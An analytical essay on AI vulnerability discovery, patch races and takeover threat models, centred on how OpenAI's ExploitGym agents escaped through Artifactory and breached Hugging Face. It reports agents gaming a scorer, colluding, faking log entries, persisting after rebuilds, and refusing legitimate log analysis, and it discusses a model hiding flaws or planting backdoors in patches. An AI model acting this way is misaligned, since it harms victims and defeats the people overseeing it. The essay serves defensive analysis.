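Large software makers seem to be repairing more flaws than before. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations published, and found that the total was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. In June, notable organisations published about 1,500 serious flaws, which Epoch AI put at more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI later raised that earlier record from about 440 to about 490, so the June figure is closer to three times the record.

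Companies usually publish a flaw in their own product when they have a fix, so these counts are better evidence of repair than a count of flaws found. But we can't use them to calculate what share of known flaws the companies have fixed, because they exclude unpublished flaws. Epoch AI adds that part of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws.

### A fix shows attackers where to look

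Publishing a fix protects the people who install it but endangers everyone else, because it reveals the flaw. For example, a fix for the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found has to check that the sender's credentials fit in the space set aside for them. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see which function changed and that this check was missing.

A fix takes away much of a stronger model's advantage. In Semgrep's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw only when it was given just the faulty function. A fix narrows the search in the same way, so a model that could never have found a flaw by itself may then be able to identify it, although it still has to build an exploit.

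Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw. This delay keeps the explanation from attackers, but they can still read the corrected code. With open-source software, they can often read it before ordinary users have a new version to install.

A strong model can quickly build an exploit for a known flaw. Mythos Preview did so in less than a day for one in Linux. Real attackers have been much slower. The Next Web reports that the median time between a flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue and its first recorded use in attacks was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. These figures don't prove that AI caused the drop, and the median excludes flaws that nobody exploited.

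The 80-day figure also suggests that many people install fixes slowly. If nearly everybody updated within a week or two, attackers would gain little by starting to attack a flaw after 80 days. The criminals who spread the Coruna kit in late 2025 could only break into iPhones that had missed about two years of updates, and they evidently expected to find enough of them. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, now recommends patching within three days if attackers are already using a flaw and it is either exposed to the internet or could do great damage. That is very fast for a hospital or a power company, but Mythos Preview wrote its exploit in less time.

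Garrity argues that the danger is exaggerated because attackers have used only 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. That is reassuring so far, but many of the flaws are recent. The low number could also mean that users installed the patches in time, which is what Glasswing is for.

### How long does a lead last?

Defenders with the leading model have until attackers get a similar one to prepare. AISI calls this the preparation time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it by matching new open-weight models to older closed models that did about as well. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. For most of 2025, the gap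 had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But neither open model had matched Mythos Preview, and AISI doesn't claim that the next ones will within seven months.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model with a lead of four to seven months can complete tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the trailing model can.

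Rival companies can catch up sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic launched Glasswing. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that AISI judged it comparable to Mythos Preview a week later, when anybody could already use it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

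But Mythos Preview's real lead was longer than 16 days, because Anthropic had been using the model before announcing it and GPT-5.5 remained far behind at building browser exploits. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months.

### Two races against the same lead

Whether a lead of four months is long enough depends on who has to do the repairs. The days in this example are invented:

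| Step | Volunteer project | Company with automatic updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' leading model finds the flaw | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developers receive a confirmed report | Day 60 | Day 5 |
| They finish the fix | Day 105 | Day 19 |
| They release it | Day 135 | Day 26 |
| Nine in ten machines have it | Day 225 | Day 56 |

Attackers get an equally good model on day 120. By then, nine in ten of the company's users have had the fix for 64 days. The volunteer project doesn't release a fix until 15 days later, and most of its users remain exposed for weeks after that. With a lead of seven months, or 210 days, nearly nine in ten machines running the project's software would have the fix before attackers caught up.

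The lead gives less protection than this suggests, because from day 26 somebody with a weaker model can study the company's fix and attack users who haven't installed it. Unlike a longer lead, faster installation shortens the time users are exposed, and so does a protection that works without the fix, such as a firewall rule that blocks the dangerous input.

### Who gets the leading model first?

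Early access has clearly helped the organisations that got it. They found the 10,000 serious flaws, a count that excludes those Anthropic itself found in open-source software. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox. Even Garrity thinks giving defenders the best models is more likely to harden software than to help attackers.

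OpenAI also has a programme for trusted partners, which Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) dates to 7 May, a month after Glasswing. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's Daybreak as a similar effort to find and fix flaws. Some of the rise in published flaws may therefore come from OpenAI's work rather than Glasswing.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. That brought the total to about 200, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. It has since offered more of them the use of a newer model, Mythos 5, through Claude Security, which lets them scan their code without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in credits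 for open-source security.

Credits pay for searching, but many defenders lack people to do the repairs. Anthropic intends OSS Scanner for teams that already keep up with their serious reports and have time for more, which rules out the most overworked projects. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that operators of critical infrastructure find patching especially difficult, and she questions how much organisations with fewer resources will benefit. She also asks whether AI companies should decide which defenders get access.

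Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) allows the company to look for flaws in closed-source products only with authorisation. A manufacturer that has gone out of business can't give permission or publish a fix, so its closed-source products fall outside Anthropic's search.

### When the leading model is the attacker

A long lead helps defenders who have early access, because it gives them more time for repairs, but it hurts them if the attacker has the leading model or is the leading model. In the example above, the attacker would know of the flaw on day 0, but the defenders' near-peer models would not find it until about day 120, and repairs could not begin before then. The company's users would be mostly safe by day 176, and the volunteer project's by day 345. The defenders' delay in this case is the lead plus the repair time, so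 they need both to be short.

Early access also depends on the model reporting what it finds. A model that found 100 flaws and reported 95 would look like an excellent scanner. For each finding in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a fingerprint computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can check that they match. This helps to hold Anthropic to account for the flaws it knows about. The ledger can't expose a flaw that the model didn't report, because that flaw would have no entry.

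Defenders could plant flaws in a program to see whether the model reports them, or run other companies' models on the same code and compare the lists of flaws. These checks would catch a model that left out easy flaws. A more careful model would leave out only the flaws it predicted the others would miss, which are the residual flaws that a near-peer model can't find.

Mythos Preview now writes patches for many Glasswing partners. A hostile model in that role could do further damage by fixing the flaw it had reported and secretly adding another. None of the evidence here shows that any model has done this or has hidden flaws from its users. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software without permission in simulations, so defenders can't assume that a leading model will stay within its instructions. They can at least have a different company's model check every patch, which should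 be easier than searching the whole program because the patch shows exactly which lines have changed.

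## Would the flaws that defenders missed be enough for one AI to overpower the others?

The flaws that defenders missed would let an attacker into particular machines. It would need much more to take over, because people and other AIs would still control every machine it hadn't reached. They could cut it off, rebuild what it had damaged and fight back.

### Why many similar AIs might hold one in check

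The idea that comparable AIs would restrain each other goes back at least to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected progress to come from many projects that borrow from each other, while Yudkowsky thought a single one might suddenly leave the rest behind. Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds gave reasons to expect gradual progress, and Buterin's 2025 response to AI 2027 made the case for software. Put together, the argument has five steps:

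1. AI improves gradually, so when one system becomes very capable, others are only slightly behind.
2. Different companies and governments run these systems, and most of them won't help the leader take over.
3. The other systems search the world's software and fix most of the flaws the leader could use.
4. The leader can still break into some computers, but not into enough of them to stop everybody else from responding.
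5. The others notice the attack. Together they have more computers, money and people than the leader, so they shut it out.

Kokotajlo's worry about a six-month lead still applies. Yudkowsky doubts that people will build the defences in time, which is an objection to step 3.

For software, their worry is probably strongest at step 5. The leader doesn't have to match the combined strength of its rivals if it can break into the computers they would use to fight back. Rival AIs run in data centres, whose software also has flaws. An attacker inside them could switch the rivals off, so five near-peer models might put up no more resistance than one. The attacker could also collect flaws quietly for months, then use them all on a single day of its choosing.

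The missed flaws would be enough only if the attacker could use them to get into many systems, stay hidden long enough, and keep its access when people start repairing those systems. We can check some of this against the best-documented break-in by AI agents.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using *ExploitGym* to test how well its models could exploit known flaws. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The agents could download software packages through Artifactory, a product made by JFrog that OpenAI ran in its research environment. They got out through Artifactory, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

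The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Some *ExploitGym* tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other had never been solved by any model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through Artifactory and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to generate the right answers, but they thought a scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

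The attack on Hugging Face began with 14 working login tokens that users had left in a public dataset. An agent used one of them to upload a dataset in a format that can refer to data stored elsewhere, and made it refer to a file of passwords on Hugging Face's own server. When the server prepared a preview of the dataset, it returned the passwords. Later that day, an agent uploaded a dataset with a command hidden in its settings, and the server ran it. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that work together).

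Counting the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, they used nearly every kind of weakness there is:

| Weakness | Example | Could a source scan have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days in a bought product | Several flaws in Artifactory | Yes |
| Zero-days in a company's own code | Hugging Face's handling of datasets | Yes |
| A publicly known flaw | The Linux kernel on an OpenAI machine | It was already known |
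| Leaked logins | The 14 Hugging Face tokens | No |
| A service that asked for no login | A customer's application on Modal, a cloud company | Perhaps, if somebody had scanned that application |
| Valuable secrets within easy reach | Passwords on machines that process strangers' files | Only if the scan covered the settings too |

It isn't clear that the agents needed a large capability advantage. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of them ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the research model was similar in scale to Sol and had been trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. An agent running Sol also repeated the hidden-command attack, although another agent had discovered it. The agents' persistence and number may have mattered as much as their skill at finding flaws.

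For the same reason, we can't assume that these were residual flaws, meaning ones that near-peer models would miss. A fairly cheap test would be to run several weaker models over the old versions of Artifactory and of Hugging Face's code and see how many of the flaws they find.

### How long the agents went unnoticed

The agents had been misusing Artifactory for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. These are the main dates from OpenAI's and METR's accounts:

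| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | An alarm alerts OpenAI's staff, who trace the activity to *ExploitGym* and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Artifactory crashes, and staff discover the takeover and rebuild it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
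| 11 July | Agents steal passwords from Hugging Face and run commands there |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible |

Hugging Face caught the attack in about two days, over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts through its security alerts. But step 5 of the many-AIs argument assumes that the others know whom to shut out, and Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI worked that out a week after the lockout, when its staff found stolen Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and the two companies compared evidence.

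OpenAI's problem was mostly that staff saw warning signs but didn't grasp how serious they were. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several of them. OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans very openly, though it is easy to make in hindsight.

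They were also noisy. They set off the June alarm by scanning OpenAI's network, and they crashed Artifactory by using it so heavily. When they tried to hide what they had done, they were nearly always trying to fool the imagined scorer rather than people. An attacker that wanted to stay hidden from humans could have been much more careful.

The attack had also weakened before Hugging Face stopped it. METR found that many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all eleven main coordinators it had identified. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them but doesn't know why. The remaining agents still copied four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off the next day. We don't know how well the same response would have worked against all 700 agents.

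### Whether access survives repair

When OpenAI discovered the first takeover of Artifactory, it rebuilt the system, removed a password the agents had shared, and blocked the part of the program with the flaw. This closed the first way in. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight that night, agents were back on the internet through another flaw in the same product.

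On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. They could use these to create new administrator credentials whenever they wanted, so they didn't need a hidden program to keep them connected, which is what responders usually look for.

OpenAI's final clean-up was much more thorough. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the whole cluster. They also blocked *ExploitGym* and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July.

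OpenAI could do this because it controlled the computers the model ran on. If an AI's owner wanted the attack to continue, or if the AI had copied itself to other machines, the defenders couldn't just switch it off. OpenAI describes no attempt by these agents to copy their model to other machines, so we can't learn from this case how hard that would have been to stop.

Using the flaws did reveal them. Hugging Face fixed both flaws in its dataset code, and OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaws to JFrog. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory list eight flaws found through this work. An attacker could no longer have used the same flaws against other companies, at least those that had installed the update.

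However, a victim usually has a harder time working out what happened. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, while most victims have only the logs of their own systems. Logs can also be wrong, since the agents learned to make their records show a harmless command while a different one ran. METR found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, and every case was a small test. An attacker with better control over a victim's logs might be able to use a zero-day several times before anybody identified it.

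### Would the other AIs side with the defenders?

METR's findings count against step 2. When the attack began, over 90 per cent of the agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but wanted to help the other agents. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking, but that seems inconsistent with the transcripts METR read.

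Still, nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, and the rest came from the same company. We wouldn't expect them to check each other as models from rival companies might, so a thousand copies of one model shouldn't count as a thousand independent AIs in the argument.

A model from another company did help Hugging Face investigate the attack. Its staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but the models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken days. GLM-5.2 completed far fewer steps than the leading models in AISI's simulated network attacks, so a clearly weaker model was good enough for this job. However, analysing logs after an attack is easier than stopping one in progress.

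METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts because there were far too many for people to read. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that it can't rule out that Sol misled the investigators. Having another company's model check the work would be safer, as long as that model doesn't refuse.

### How many systems would have to fall?

One company's loss is a long way from the defeat of every rival. Suppose an attacker has to get into a certain number of separate organisations to prevent any effective response, and its chances in different organisations are independent:

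| Chance of getting into each one | Into all 5 | Into all 20 | Into all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.001% | practically zero |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

An attacker that succeeds nine times out of ten is a serious threat to any one organisation, but if it attacked 20, it would probably fail to get into at least one. Any organisation it failed to enter could warn the others and help them rebuild.

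Shared software can make it easier for an attacker to break into every organisation. If all 20 run the same product in an exposed position, and the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of holding a flaw that lets it take control of that product, it has a 30 per cent chance of getting into all 20. If it needed a separate flaw for each organisation, and each flaw worked nine times out of ten, its chance would be 12 per cent. The Hugging Face attack involved both kinds of flaw. A flaw in Hugging Face's own dataset code is useful only against Hugging Face, but a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory could work against any customer with the same version and a similar set-up. If defenders also rely on one model to scan their shared software, they will tend to miss the same flaw. Shared software also makes repairs easier, since one update from JFrog can protect every customer that installs it.

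The attacker also has to avoid discovery in every organisation it has broken into at the same time. Suppose it needs to keep its access to 20 organisations for four weeks while it prepares, and each has a 2 per cent chance per week of noticing. The chance that none of them notices is 0.98^80, or about 20 per cent. If the attacker could do everything in one day and was no easier to notice, that chance would rise to about 94 per cent. Moving faster tends to make an attacker easier to notice, as OpenAI's agents were, but they still spread through much of Hugging Face in 13 hours.

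These examples don't cover cases where an organisation notices and does nothing. OpenAI's staff noticed on 27 June, so a warning should count here only if somebody acts on it.

### Some systems, most systems or all at once

People who say that a leading AI could "hack everything" might mean any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The leader can break into some systems | One real break-in | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems |
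| It can break into most of the important ones | Tests of a leading model on a fair sample of power companies, banks, governments and rival AI developers, after near-peer models have scanned them and with defenders watching | A few simulated networks, mostly with no live defenders |
| It can take all of them at once, with no effective response | The same tests on many organisations at the same time, in which the attacker also keeps control through rebuilding and stops people from using other means | None |

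A single break-in is enough to prove the first claim. We can't calculate a success rate from it without also knowing how many other targets the agents tried, and OpenAI mentions a variety of attempts that failed. We also can't estimate from it how often AI break-ins go unnoticed, because nobody can report a break-in they haven't noticed.

The agents weren't aiming for control either. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face engineer, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a disclosure that lists only five customer datasets whose contents the agents reached, all apparently related to the test. The agents had administrator-level access and might have done far more damage if they had wanted to, so the limited harm is only weak evidence that a hostile AI would have done as little.

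Governments and companies could start collecting evidence on the second claim now. They could have a leading model attack organisations that a near-peer model has already scanned, and record how many it gets into and how many of those detect and remove it. The sample should include groups of organisations that share software, because testing them separately would not show whether one flaw could open all of them.

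The third claim is much harder to test, and much harder for an attacker to achieve. Defenders can unplug network cables, switch off data centres or restore machines from offline backups. An attacker would have to prevent this at nearly every important organisation, or break in again after each repair using flaws the defenders hadn't yet found. OpenAI's agents returned once after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, but this was at one company, and OpenAI had restarted the test that set them going.
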